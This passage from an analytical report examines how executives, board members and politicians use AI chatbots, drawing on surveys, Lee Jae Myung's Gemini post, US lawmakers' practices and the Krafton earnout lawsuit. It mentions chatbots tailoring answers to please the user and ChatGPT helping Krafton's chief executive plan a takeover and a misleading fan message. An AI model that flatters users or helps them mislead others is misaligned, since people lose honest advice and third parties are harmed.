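
Capgemini found a similar pattern among more senior people. Of the executives it surveyed, 29% said AI's main role in their top-level decisions was to augment or challenge their strategic thinking. Most of the rest used it mainly for research, analysis, emails, meeting notes and documents. Of the five uses, looking up and drafting are far more common than seeking a second opinion.

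Common uses such as searching and summarising could be harmful. If AI influences executives mostly through the facts and options they see, it would do so through these uses, which executives would report only as ways to be more productive.

Executives also seem to consult AI more when alone than in meetings. In Capgemini's sample, 59% used it actively or selectively on their own, while 7% used it in all group meetings, such as executive committees and boards, and 23% used it in some.

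### Company directors

Directors are a useful group to study because their job is largely to read papers and approve or question decisions. The surveys give very different impressions of how many use AI for this work.

*AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026) is based on 777 usable survey responses from board members in Norway, collected in January and February 2026. The Norwegian School of Economics ran the survey with Orgbrain, which sells board software. Among those who answered the question about board work, 19.5% said they used AI for it often, 37.7% occasionally and 15.5% experimentally. The researchers treat these figures as upper bounds because people already interested in AI were more likely to respond.

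Although 57% of the respondents used AI every day, most of these daily users hadn't made it a regular part of board work, even in a sample full of enthusiasts. Those who did use it for board work mainly drafted communications (43%), read or summarised papers in advance (40%) and took notes (39%). About 20% used it for risk assessment and 19% for strategic scenarios. While 53% of respondents were comfortable with AI as decision support, only 13% were comfortable with it as a decision-maker, and training made little difference to that reluctance.

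The Norwegian results are also relevant to the concern that many leaders get advice from the same AI product. Among board members who named a particular product, 91% used ChatGPT. Of those who answered a question about data, 17% said they actively shared strategic or business-critical information with these tools.

American surveys report much higher use. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that 82% of the 104 US public company directors surveyed had used generative AI in their board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. The magazine ran the survey with the research arm of Diligent, a board-software company. OnBoard (2026), another board-software company, puts the figure at 92%, up from 69% a year earlier.

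Both surveys count a director as a user even if they only once asked ChatGPT to explain a tax rule. The Norwegian figure is much stricter because it counts only those who use AI often. Including those who use it occasionally or experimentally would raise the figure to 73%, fairly close to the American results. OnBoard's respondents may also not all be directors, as its headline suggests they are. Fortune's *Most boards have no AI policy—their directors use it anyway*, an article that OnBoard paid for, describes them as 531 "governance professionals", which could include company secretaries and others who serve boards without sitting on them.

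People who work with directors often don't know whether those directors use AI. Cooper and Morrison (2026), in *How boards are using AI today*, report for the accounting firm Deloitte that most respondents to a survey of Society for Corporate Governance members (Deloitte, *Board use of AI*, 2026) didn't know whether their directors were using advanced technology tools at all. Directors themselves have an incomplete view of their colleagues' AI use. In the *Corporate Board Member* survey, 49% had heard of board members using public AI tools for board work, but 96% knew of no case in which someone had entered board materials into an unapproved tool.

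This is some evidence that consultation is private, but not knowing about a colleague's habits is weak evidence that the habits matter, since a company secretary wouldn't know which newspapers the directors read either.

### The questions side by side

| Survey and respondents | What they were asked about | Type of question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues: almost 6,000 executives, four countries | Hours of personal AI use in a typical working week | Habit | 72% use it; average 1.5 hours |
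| Capgemini Research Institute: 500 top executives | Using AI "to support or inform" strategic decisions | Habit | 17% actively, 42% selectively |
| Confluent: 200 British leaders | Using AI to make decisions ("the majority" of them, in the press release) | Habit, loosely worded | 62% |
| General Assembly: over 500 senior leaders, US and Britain | Tasks for which they use AI | Habit | 69% search; 27% scenario planning |
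| Lang and colleagues: 777 Norwegian board members | How often they use AI in board work | Habit | 19.5% often |
| Corporate Board Member: 104 US directors | Any use of generative AI for board work in six months | Any use | 82% |
| OnBoard: 531 "governance professionals" | Any use of AI for board work in six months | Any use | 92% |
| SAP: 300 US executives | Overriding a planned decision because of AI; letting AI decide | Hypothetical | 44%; 38% |
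| IBM Institute for Business Value: 2,000 chief executives and equivalents | Comfort with strategic decisions "based on AI-generated input" | Attitude | 64% |
| EY: corporate growth leaders | Trusting AI output for key growth decisions | Attitude | 34% or fewer |

Differences in question wording explain much of the spread in survey results. Questions about any use in a six-month period produce the highest numbers, and questions about regular use for serious decisions produce the lowest. Results for hypothetical and attitude questions fall in between, and a small wording change, such as "input" to "output", seems able to shift them by thirty points.

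Sampling probably explains some of the rest. SAP's and Capgemini's respondents work for very large companies. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed firms of all sizes (a German business with one employee could qualify), and in their British data, larger firms are more likely to use AI. Some respondents to business surveys may not be executives. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which impostors made up more than 80% of some groups in paid online surveys. In the United States and Britain, they recruited executives by telephone, confirmed their jobs and didn't pay them.

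Survey design can greatly affect estimates of AI use. The consultancy McKinsey, using a paid internet survey, estimated that about 88% of organisations used AI in 2025. A US Census Bureau survey, whose respondents typically aren't executives, put the figure at around 9% in 2024. Adoption grew between the two surveys, but by far less than the roughly tenfold difference in their estimates.

Companies that sponsor surveys tend to find a need for what they sell. Confluent, which sells real-time data software, reported that 91% of leaders would feel more confident using AI if it had real-time data. SAP's release moves from executives' trust in AI to the need for reliable business data, and then to an SAP product that supplies it. A sponsor can shape the findings without inventing answers, because it chooses the questions and decides which result becomes the headline.

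Sponsorship doesn't always inflate reported AI use. General Assembly sells training, so it benefits if leaders seem to use AI superficially, whereas companies that sell secure board software benefit if directors use it heavily but carelessly.

Respondents also have reasons to overstate or understate their AI use. An executive may overstate it to avoid seeming out of date. But Capgemini's report cites an SAP study in which 54% of top executives admitted to concealing their AI habits. Among the executives in Capgemini's own survey who preferred not to discuss their use publicly, 72% cited the damage to their reputation if an AI-influenced decision went wrong.

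### What conversation logs add

Usage logs record what people typed, so researchers don't have to rely on users to describe their own habits accurately. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, sorted work-related messages by what the user wanted. According to the Capgemini Research Institute's summary, 56% of these messages were requests to carry out a task, such as drafting an email or writing code, 35% were requests for information or advice, and 9% contained no request.

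The study also classified messages by the kind of work involved, and 58% fell into two broad groups. One covered finding, recording and interpreting information, and the other covered decisions, advice, problem-solving and creative thought. Looking for information, making decisions and solving problems were among the five most common activities in nearly every occupation, from management to sales. Asking a chatbot for help with a decision is therefore normal at work, and these results don't show that it is specific to people in charge.

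If executives divided their time with AI the way everyone else divides their messages, the average executive would spend about half an hour a week asking it for information or advice, but nobody has shown that this assumption holds. The study doesn't separate out leaders, and a category such as "management" groups the head of a bank with the manager of one of its branches. Anthropic's 2026 study of disempowerment patterns in conversations with its chatbot, Claude, is more relevant to the worry about influence, but it doesn't separate out leaders either.

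Leaders are too few to show up in usage data unless a study samples them specifically. An average over millions of users would look the same whether the chief executives of the thousand largest companies asked ChatGPT about every decision or never used it. Message counts also don't measure the number or importance of decisions, since ten messages may concern one choice of supplier and a single message may concern a merger. The log usually ends before anyone makes a decision.

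An AI company could fill part of this gap by recruiting executives willing to share their chats and to record their views before asking and their decisions afterwards. Executives making the most consequential decisions would have the most reason to refuse, since their chats might discuss an unannounced merger or a plan to dismiss a colleague.

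## Political leaders who have said they consult chatbots

When a named politician describes consulting a chatbot, other people can often find out what the politician already thought, what happened afterwards and who objected. Anonymous survey answers don't allow this because they aren't linked to a specific decision.

### Sweden's second opinion

Danh reports that Kristersson gave *Dagens industri* two examples of what he asked chatbots: "What have others done?" and "should we think the complete opposite?" Asking for the opposite is seeking a second opinion in the strict sense, because he must already have a view to oppose. Asking what others have done is closer to looking up a fact, and he can do it before he has a view. It may also affect his decisions more, since he may never consider a policy that the answer leaves out.

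Kristersson added that other cabinet members used AI in their daily work. Neither he nor his critics pointed to a Swedish decision that had changed as a result.

The objections were about security, bias and democracy. Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, warned in the newspaper *Aftonbladet* against putting sensitive information into such tools. Kristersson's spokesperson, Tom Samuelsson, replied that nothing security-sensitive went into them and that the prime minister used them to get a rough idea. That answers the worry about secret documents, but anyone able to read a year of a prime minister's ordinary questions would still learn what worried him and when. Asking for the opposite view would also reveal the government's current thinking, because he has to type it in for the request to work.

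Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, told *Dagens Nyheter* that chatbots reflect the views of the people who build them, and that relying on them for simple things could lead to overconfidence. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," Dignum said. As an objection to taking advice, this would also rule out consulting Kristersson's officials and friends, since Swedes didn't vote for them either. It is a stronger objection to delegating decisions. Dignum's point about overconfidence is a prediction that small uses grow into large ones. The same prediction is part of the quiet-influence view, and one interview can't confirm or refute it.

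Kristersson is still prime minister. His bloc lost its majority in the election of 13 September 2026, winning 173 seats to the left's 176, but parliament confirmed him for a second term on 30 November, according to *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power* (Cole, 2026). He presented his ministers on 4 December (government announcement, *Sveriges nya regering*, Regeringskansliet, 2026). The election result doesn't show what Swedes think of his chatbot use, because much of the campaign was about whether the far right should enter government.

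### South Korea: "I asked Gemini"

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, went further than Kristersson and published a chatbot's answer in a dispute over whether the heads of two new bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service, should attend Cabinet meetings. Critics said attendance would compromise the investigators' independence, since they might have to investigate the president, his party or his officials. Lee's own criminal trials on corruption allegations have been on hold since he took office.

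Past practice supported the critics. 凤凰网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the South Korean newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*, says that in the 25 years from 2000 the prosecutor general never attended a Cabinet meeting and the police chief attended only three.

The order of events matters for judging what the chatbot contributed:

- **Around the start of 2026:** Lee began calling for the heads of agencies that sit under ministries to attend Cabinet meetings. The Chinese summary dates this to the end of 2025, and Yi to January.
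- **April:** Lee told Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that Gemini, Google's chatbot, occasionally gave answers that missed the question.
- **2 October:** The government abolished the old prosecutors' office, and the two new agencies came into being.
- **13 October:** Lee argued publicly, at a Cabinet meeting, that the investigators should attend.
- **20 October:** Kim Ji-yong, the first head of the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, attended a Cabinet meeting, and the opposition protested.
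- **21 October:** Lee posted Gemini's answer on X under the heading "I asked Gemini".
- **22 October:** Lee and his office explained why he had done it.

The answer Lee posted described the case against attendance as unconstitutional and as "sophistry" that denied the president's power to supervise the executive, according to 이 (2026), in *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적*, a report in the newspaper *Segye Ilbo*. Lee added his own arguments, writing that the heads of the forestry, fire and coast guard agencies already attended and that treating investigators as special was a bad habit that needed correcting. He also promised not to direct individual investigations, just as he did not tell ministers which permits to grant.

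### One chatbot, several answers

Opposition politicians and *Chosun Ilbo* then put their own questions to Gemini.

| Who asked | What they asked about | Gemini's answer, as they presented it |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Jae Myung, president | Whether the two chiefs may attend Cabinet meetings | The claim that they may not is "sophistry" |
| Kim Jae-won, People Power Party | Whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality | It could create a perception of compromised independence |
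| Yoon Sang-hyun, People Power Party | The investigation chief's participation | Regular attendance is inappropriate |
| Na Kyung-won, People Power Party | The same dispute | Justifying attendance by the president's supervisory power could threaten neutrality |
| *Chosun Ilbo* | Whether it is right to have the chiefs attend | It is uncommon under the meeting's rules, and in principle they are not among those who attend |
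| Jang Dong-hyeok, leader of the People Power Party | Lee's halted trials | "Of course they should resume" |

Na accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

These answers conflict less than the politicians implied. Lee asked what the president is allowed to do, and Kim Jae-won asked how inviting the investigators would look. A constitutional lawyer could correctly tell Lee that the president may invite them and tell Kim that doing so would damage public trust. Even the answer to *Chosun Ilbo* is compatible with a president inviting people who don't normally come. The word "sophistry" is the hardest part to reconcile with the other answers, because it implies that the critics had no case, and most of the other answers set out parts of that case.

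Wording may not explain all of the difference. Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, in an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that Han describes, noted that chatbots can respond differently even to identical questions. Some critics in South Korea added that AI tends to tailor its answers to the user, and that Lee had quoted the answer he got without allowing for that. The politicians each asked their own question and published an answer that suited them, so their examples can't separate these causes. A proper test would put Lee's exact question to Gemini many times from fresh accounts, then do the same with the wording reversed.

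The opposition's answers clearly showed that Gemini couldn't settle the argument, but they were no better than Lee's as evidence about who belongs in a Cabinet meeting. Some of the politicians seem to have wanted to use Gemini's answers as evidence while objecting to Lee doing the same. Yoon cited his answer in a formal parliamentary audit, and Kim told Lee to stop using Gemini to present unfounded claims as true.

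### What Gemini changed

On the public record, Gemini did not cause Lee's decision. For at least nine months before he posted Gemini's answer, Lee had been calling for the agency heads to attend, and he had publicly defended the practice eight days before the post. *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐”* (박, 2026) reports that his press secretary, Sung Ki-hong, said the reasoning in the post was already the president's conviction and that Lee had not discovered it through AI. Lee said he had cited Gemini to show that the criticism contradicted basic logic and facts, not because he lacked an answer.

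The people who gave these explanations had an interest in doing so, but at least one critic finds the same thing likely. In *Stop saying these things about AI*, an opinion column in *The Korea Herald*, Lim (2026) complains that the post made it look as if Lee had consulted neither the ministries that interpret statutes nor constitutional scholars, but doubts that the government reached the decision that way. This consultation therefore does not count as one that changed a decision.

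The record dates only Lee's public statements, and he could have asked Gemini about the matter privately before making any of them. His remark to Hassabis suggests that he was already familiar with the product by April. It is also possible that his position hardened between statements. On 22 October he said that abandoning his right and duty to supervise state affairs would violate the constitution, which leaves little room for compromise. If he used equally strong language on 13 October, Gemini's answer probably added nothing. If he was milder then, the answer he read in between, or the attacks on him, may have stiffened his position.

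Lee's office also said that he "only checked facts on laws with the AI". That is partly true. The Government Organization Act places both agencies under the president's authority, which is a fact anyone can check. But whether excluding their heads from a meeting is unconstitutional is a matter of interpretation, and "sophistry" is an insult. The *Segye Ilbo* report on the post raises a related objection, that a private company's AI had replaced an official legal review. Parliament could have summoned and questioned the person who wrote an official opinion.

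Lee had already made his decision and wanted an apparently neutral party to endorse it in public, which none of the five uses, from looking up to delegating, quite describes. If this had worked, the model would have influenced voters and legislators but not the president's own decision. Leaders have long used commissioned reports and friendly professors in this way, but a chatbot is faster and cheaper, and readers may assume that it is impartial.

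The president's appeal to Gemini did not succeed. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the minor opposition Reform Party, asked why the country should not "just replace the president with Gemini". According to Lim, people joked about the president's method instead of debating the policy. Even a civic group friendly to the ruling party criticised the investigators' attendance at Cabinet, arguing that the president's power to supervise agencies did not justify it. The president kept defending the practice, so neither Gemini's answer to him nor its answers to his opponents appear to have changed anyone's mind.

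Lim accepts that chatbots are useful for summarising documents and finding the relevant clause of a law, but objects to treating a plausible answer as a justified one, because the systems tend to agree with the user unless pressed for objections. Lee could also have asked for the best argument against his position, and the response would probably have included much of what his opponents posted over the next two days.

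### Admissions without detail

Reporters on Air Force One asked President Trump in September 2026 about his personal use of AI. "I use AI. Yes, I do," Trump said. Asked how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." Han points out that this doesn't show whether Trump consults chatbots on policy or law. He may not have meant chatbots at all, since his social media accounts have carried AI-generated pictures of him as a pope and as a king.

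In October 2025, US Major General William Taylor, who commanded thousands of soldiers in South Korea as head of the Eighth Army, told reporters at a military conference that he and his chatbot had become close. He said he was using AI to work on decisions affecting his organisation and its readiness. His remarks leave open whether he asked about training schedules or war plans, and whether he ever changed his mind as a result.

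Both admissions follow a common pattern. A powerful person confirms using AI but doesn't say what they asked, at what stage of the decision they asked it, or what the outcome was. Without those details, no one can judge the AI's influence.

### What members of Congress ask

American legislators have given more detail. *The Washington Post* interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and aides for an August 2026 report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). The news site NOTUS had spoken to over a dozen Democratic senators that April for *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill are learning to love AI* (Bobic and Larreal, 2026), and most of them favoured Anthropic's Claude.

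Senator Tommy Tuberville, a Republican, talks to ChatGPT on long drives across Alabama. He asks about Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes for older people and for people on low incomes, and ChatGPT answers aloud. Tuberville compared it to talking to an expert who may not be entirely correct but will "put you on the right path". He can't easily check a source while driving. Because he isn't making a particular decision on these drives, any influence is very hard to trace. If a future vote on Medicaid is based partly on something he heard from ChatGPT, he may not remember where he heard it.

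Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent, consulted Claude during a hearing to get figures on wind and solar capacity before questioning the energy secretary, Chris Wright, about the government's cancellation of renewable energy projects. King told NOTUS that he used Claude "all the time" and found it very useful for data, but that one had to be careful with its analysis. In this case, Claude gave him material for a line of questioning he already had in mind. A hearing is also a fairly safe place to use a doubtful number, because the energy secretary has every reason to correct it on the spot.

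While working on a bipartisan housing bill that passed in 2026, Representative Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up single-family homes. The answer could have affected which towns he worried about and perhaps which remedies he favoured, but Flood did not say that it changed the bill.

Senator Brian Schatz's use of AI leaves the most room for it to influence decisions, of all the uses that senators described. Schatz, a Democrat on the committee that allocates federal spending, used AI to analyse the many funding requests he reviews from non-profit organisations. If a hypothetical senator had 300 requests and time to read 40 closely, using a model's summaries to choose those 40 would in effect reject most of the others, even if the senator made every award personally. An applicant who lost out because of a poor summary would have no way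 to know. Schatz told NOTUS that he was careful because AI was wrong more often than people were.

Other uses were more limited. Elizabeth Warren uses a chatbot to look up demographic information. Chris Murphy, who wants strict rules on AI to protect children, uses Claude to find an analogy or the right word. Bernie Sanders released a video of himself questioning Claude about data privacy and data centres, which was more a public demonstration than a consultation. Representative Jake Auchincloss's office built a bot from everything he had published to keep track of his positions. The bot could make him more consistent, or less willing to change those positions.

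Some colleagues remain wary. Dick Durbin said he did not trust the tools completely, and Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wanted to make sure that "we're using AI, and AI isn't using us". Others see more danger in not using AI. Cory Booker said it would be "malpractice" to leave AI out of a communication strategy, and Andy Kim thought it could improve services to constituents.

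Congress also has a conflict of interest that most users don't. As the *Post* notes, lawmakers are responsible for regulating the companies that make chatbots. A senator who asks ChatGPT how strictly to regulate AI is consulting a product whose maker has a stake in the answer. Lobbyists have a stake too, but a senator who meets one knows whom the lobbyist represents.

### What the rules in Congress allow

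The House and Senate have both approved Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House has also approved Claude. The House policy dates from September 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* reproduces the Senate's notice offering each employee a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT, on top of free access to Copilot. The notice describes Copilot as suitable for routine work such as summarising information, preparing "talking points and briefing material", and research and analysis. Much of what a senator reads before making a decision is material of this kind.

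Claude was nevertheless the most common choice among the Democratic senators NOTUS interviewed. This doesn't necessarily break a rule, because the notice approves tools for use with Senate data, and a senator who asks a chatbot about solar capacity isn't sharing any. But it means a list of approved products is a poor guide to which chatbots senators themselves consult.

House guidance forbids staff to enter sensitive material, such as constituents' details, into AI tools, or to use AI to make deepfakes, take personnel decisions or finalise legislation. The ban on finalising legislation rules out delegation, at least on paper, because a person must settle the final text of a bill, but it doesn't restrict the use of AI for first drafts. If an adviser's power lies mainly in choosing the options, as Schattschneider's remark about alternatives suggests, the House has regulated the less important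 stage of the process.

Copilot declines requests to criticise a party or a politician, so aides who want help with an attack line have a reason to use another tool. Roughly half of the 6,000 Copilot licences that the House bought are in use.

Offenders can in theory lose access to the tools, lose their jobs, or face fines and prison, but nobody the *Post* asked knew of a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined anyone. Most of the staff it interviewed said they didn't know the rules, and a former senior Republican aide described his office's practice as "a free-for-all". Catching violations depends largely on aides reporting themselves or their colleagues. Outsiders can do little to catch them because the Senate's AI policy, as FedScoop noted, isn't public.

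Individual offices may add stricter rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff may use AI to speed up their work but not to produce speeches or other final products. They must take training, keep personal information out of the tools and accept unannounced spot checks. Slotkin told NOTUS that employees are personally responsible for any information they give her. Unlike the chambers' lists of approved products, this gives staff a reason to check text before it reaches her.

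### The route through staff

In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary whose first line included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:". A staff member had copied the chatbot's answer into the public record without editing it. "Most staff use it," Luna wrote. She later added that she preferred Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, while her aide preferred Claude. She also said that an AI-written summary was not illegal, and the *Post* agreed.

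The pasted text was in the summary, so it isn't evidence that Claude shaped the amendment itself. But members face hundreds of amendments to a defence bill and often read only the summary, so an inaccurate one could influence the votes of members who have never used a chatbot.

Aides described using models for work close to their bosses' decisions. One Republican aide writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot. His subcommittee has also used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the members' questions. The choice of witnesses largely determines which arguments a committee hears. A legislator at that hearing might have asked witnesses suggested by a model questions that a model helped write, and still believed that no AI was involved.

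Representative Cleo Fields of Louisiana doesn't use AI, but his press secretary, Sydney Broome, estimates that Claude saves her three or four hours a week. She used it to find local television stations and newspapers before a town hall meeting, then telephoned them herself. She refuses to use it for anything that goes out in Fields's name, so he seems to reach his decisions without AI, even indirectly.

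Politicians without staff can use chatbots to do staff work. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, uses AI for policy research, letters to constituents, speeches and writing legislation. It may let her do work that would otherwise not get done, or that lobbyists would have been willing to do for her. It also means that no aide reviews the model's drafts before they reach her.

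On 15 November 2026 *The Mail on Sunday* published photographs that appeared to show an aide to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, using ChatGPT to work on a speech during a train journey. A fellow passenger had reportedly taken them two days earlier, before Burnham addressed the Welsh Labour conference in Cardiff. The aide had asked how to make the address "a little more emotive", according to the Press Association report *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* (Lloyd, 2026).

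Downing Street replied that Burnham "writes most of his own speeches" and that the aide had sought feedback on a finished draft, according to the AFP report in New Vision, *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026). The government also said the suggestions were not used but did not say who had written the draft, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026).

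If the denial is accurate, the consultation did not change even the speech. If it is inaccurate, making a passage of a party conference speech more emotional is still much less significant than changing policy. The episode is more useful as evidence of how visible such consultations are. The request came from an aide, Burnham may not have known about it, and the public learned of it only because someone in the carriage took a photograph. The photograph would have looked much the same if the aide had been asking which of three welfare cuts to recommend.

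### How many policymakers say AI informs their views

The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) first reported that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That puts AI roughly level with experts and web searches as a source.

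About 60% said they used AI at least once a day. They most commonly used it for background research on policies (42%), writing and editing (40%) and brainstorming (34%). Many people therefore use AI daily without saying that it informs their perspective. Some of them are surely right, since correcting a memo's grammar needn't affect anyone's opinion, but others may underestimate its influence, since background research on a policy usually informs a person's view of it.

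Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% to 57%) and to find it helpful in shaping their perspectives (30% to 23%). Thirteen percent of Democrats avoided it entirely in their daily work, compared with 5% of Republicans.

The survey includes a few elected politicians and many more officials and aides, so the 27% can't be read as a figure for legislators. It is better evidence of chatbots reaching leaders through their staff, because officials and aides write the briefings.

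Aides may also be less expert with the tools than the figures on daily use suggest. A trainer of congressional staff told AEI, a think tank, that many had fallen behind because they had never had time to learn. The trainer recalled that one of the most common early uses was thinking up names for bills that form a good acronym.

### Why the known cases can't show how common this is

These cases became public because a politician chose to talk, something went wrong, or the law required disclosure. Kristersson, King and Tuberville spoke to reporters, and Lee posted his answer himself. Luna's aide forgot to delete a line, and Burnham's aide sat near a window or an aisle, in view of others. A freedom of information request revealed the British minister Peter Kyle's ChatGPT queries. Leaders who consult chatbots discreetly, through careful aides, in countries without such laws would not appear in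 this section, however often they did it.

Selection affects which kinds of use become public, as well as how many cases do. Politicians who volunteer an example tend to pick one that sounds responsible, such as checking a fact or testing an opinion. Accidental disclosures mostly reveal drafting, because the text is published with traces of the chatbot still in it. A prime minister who asked a chatbot whether to dismiss the finance minister would have no reason to mention it, and the dismissal letter would contain no trace of the question.

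POPVOX's *expenditure trend scan* searched the available Senate spending data up to March 2026 for payments to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and found no explicit match. POPVOX warns that this doesn't prove the Senate isn't using AI tools, and Senate staff do use them. Such a search can miss free licences, personal accounts and subscriptions bundled with other software.

The response to Lee may make disclosure even rarer, because other leaders could conclude that saying less is safer. Lee was ridiculed for a week after he showed the public what Gemini had told him, while Trump declined to explain and the subject soon passed.

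There are roughly 190 heads of government in the world. If two of them say they consult a chatbot every week, newspapers will carry two stories whether ten of them do it or 150, so the number of stories doesn't show how common the practice is.

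## What disclosed conversations show

In surveys and interviews, leaders describe their own consultations, usually some time afterwards. A chat log is made during the consultation, before anyone knows how the decision will turn out, and contains the leader's exact question and the full answer. If emails and messages from the following weeks are also public, readers can see what the leader did next. They still can't tell what the leader would have decided without the chatbot.

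Few records of these conversations are public, and the two best known have different gaps. A court traced almost day by day what followed when the chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean games company, used ChatGPT, but he had deleted the most important chats, so his exact questions are lost. The British government published the questions asked by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and the answers he received, but nothing about what he did with them.

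### A payment larger than the sales behind it

Krafton bought Unknown Worlds Entertainment, the American studio behind the game *Subnautica*, in October 2021. It paid $500 million and promised an earnout of up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. The sellers later sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in corporate disputes. The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, described the deal and the dispute in a ruling of 16 March 2026 (Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*).

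The contract measured revenue over the studio's best four consecutive quarters before the end of 2025, a deadline that the sellers could extend by six months. The payment was:

earnout = 3.12 × (revenue − $69.8 million), up to a maximum of $250 million

In May 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that an August launch of *Subnautica 2* would produce an earnout of $191.8 million in the base case, which implies revenue of about $131 million. Between $69.8 million and roughly $150 million, every extra dollar of revenue would cost Krafton more than three dollars. If the game came out after the earnout deadline, Krafton would still receive the sales revenue and owe far less. So before anyone asked a chatbot about it, Krafton already had a strong reason to want a delay.

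The contract guarded against this by giving the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the chief executive, Ted Gill, operational control of the studio, including launch timing, for as long as any of the three worked there. Krafton could fire them only for cause, such as fraud, a felony or gross misconduct.

### From "difficult to cancel" to a plan

Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the acquisition. On 20 May 2025 he told Cleveland that the earnout could sharply reduce the studio's book value and that he would have to answer for it, and he asked whether there was any need to rush the release. A week later, some Krafton executives said the game was not ready. One of their colleagues wrote that he was starting to think people were looking for excuses not to pay. By the end of the month Kim had brought in Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, and the company's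 Legal Department. He was soon exploring options that included firing the three leaders.

On 2 June Park warned Kim that Krafton would probably still owe the earn-out after a dismissal for cause. She wrote that firing them would achieve little beyond punishment and would expose the company to "lawsuit and reputation risk". Kim then consulted ChatGPT and told Park, "Now, chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn ..." The word "starts" may mean that ChatGPT had given more encouraging answers earlier, but one short message about a deleted chat is weak evidence for that.

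A senior colleague and a chatbot had now both told Kim something he did not want to hear. He complained to Park that Krafton could "only be dragged around" under the contract and asked her to contact the Legal Department.

He also kept using ChatGPT and, according to Will, followed its suggestion to form an internal task force. The task force, called Project X, was to either negotiate a deal on the earnout or carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. He then asked ChatGPT what Krafton should do if the negotiations failed. It produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which Kim passed to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations.

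Kim first asked whether Krafton could cancel the payment, which was a question of contract law, and the answer was discouraging. He then asked what to do without a deal, which took the aim for granted and invited a list of methods. ChatGPT could answer both questions without contradicting itself, so its shift from discouragement to help isn't clear evidence of sycophancy. A cautious lawyer asked for the same list might have begun by repeating that the payment would probably still be due. The summary that Will quotes from the strategy doesn't include that reminder, though it does recommend outside consultation.

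Will found that over the next month "Krafton followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations", and described three of them in detail.

| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Present the dispute as one about quality and the trust of fans | Posted a message to fans on the studio's websites on 12 June, without the studio's involvement |
| "Lock down" publishing rights and access to the game's code | Took control of publishing on Steam, the largest online shop for the studio's PC games, so that the studio could not release *Subnautica 2* |
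| Prepare legal memorandums, log communications and seek outside consultation | Sent the founders a legal letter on 10 June and collected evidence of Cleveland's film work and social media posts |
| Offer key staff packages to stay and line up replacements | Will describes no matching step |
| Combine hard and soft approaches so that moderates at the studio would push for compromise | Discussed a buyout while the studio remained locked out, though Will doesn't link this to the plan |

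Kim had suggested that ChatGPT draft the message to fans. Krafton posted a version falsely stating that Cleveland and McGuire were considering an invitation to lead the game's development again.

The buyout talks stalled. On 27 June Yoon wrote to Kim, "It might actually be easier to just do a takeover." Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton sent all three leaders termination letters whose only stated reason was that they intended to release *Subnautica 2* prematurely. Krafton also removed them from the studio's board, and the new board resolved that the game could not come out without its approval.

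### What the court decided

By the trial in November 2025, Krafton had stopped defending the reason it gave in the letters. It argued instead that Cleveland and McGuire had secretly semi-retired, and that all three leaders had downloaded large amounts of company data. Will rejected both arguments. Krafton had long known about the founders' smaller roles and accepted them. The three leaders were wrong to download the data, but they did it to protect the studio's work during a takeover attempt, and they had returned the files. Neither the smaller roles nor the downloads involved the intentional dishonesty that the contract required for dismissal.

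Will reinstated Gill as chief executive, ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam, and extended the earnout deadline by 258 days, the time he had been out of the job. The founders did not get their jobs back, because under the contract the studio needed only one of the three to keep its independence. Will left the question of money for a second phase.

Much of the coverage overstated ChatGPT's part in the ruling. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026) blames the conversations in its title, but the strategy would probably have failed without them because of the contract's narrow definition of cause, the forecasts and the executives' own messages. Gioino (2026), in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million*, reported that Will noted that executives have a duty to exercise independent human judgment.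 Will's legal analysis contains no such rule. It concerns what Krafton had promised and whether it kept the promise, and would apply equally to a plan from a management consultant.

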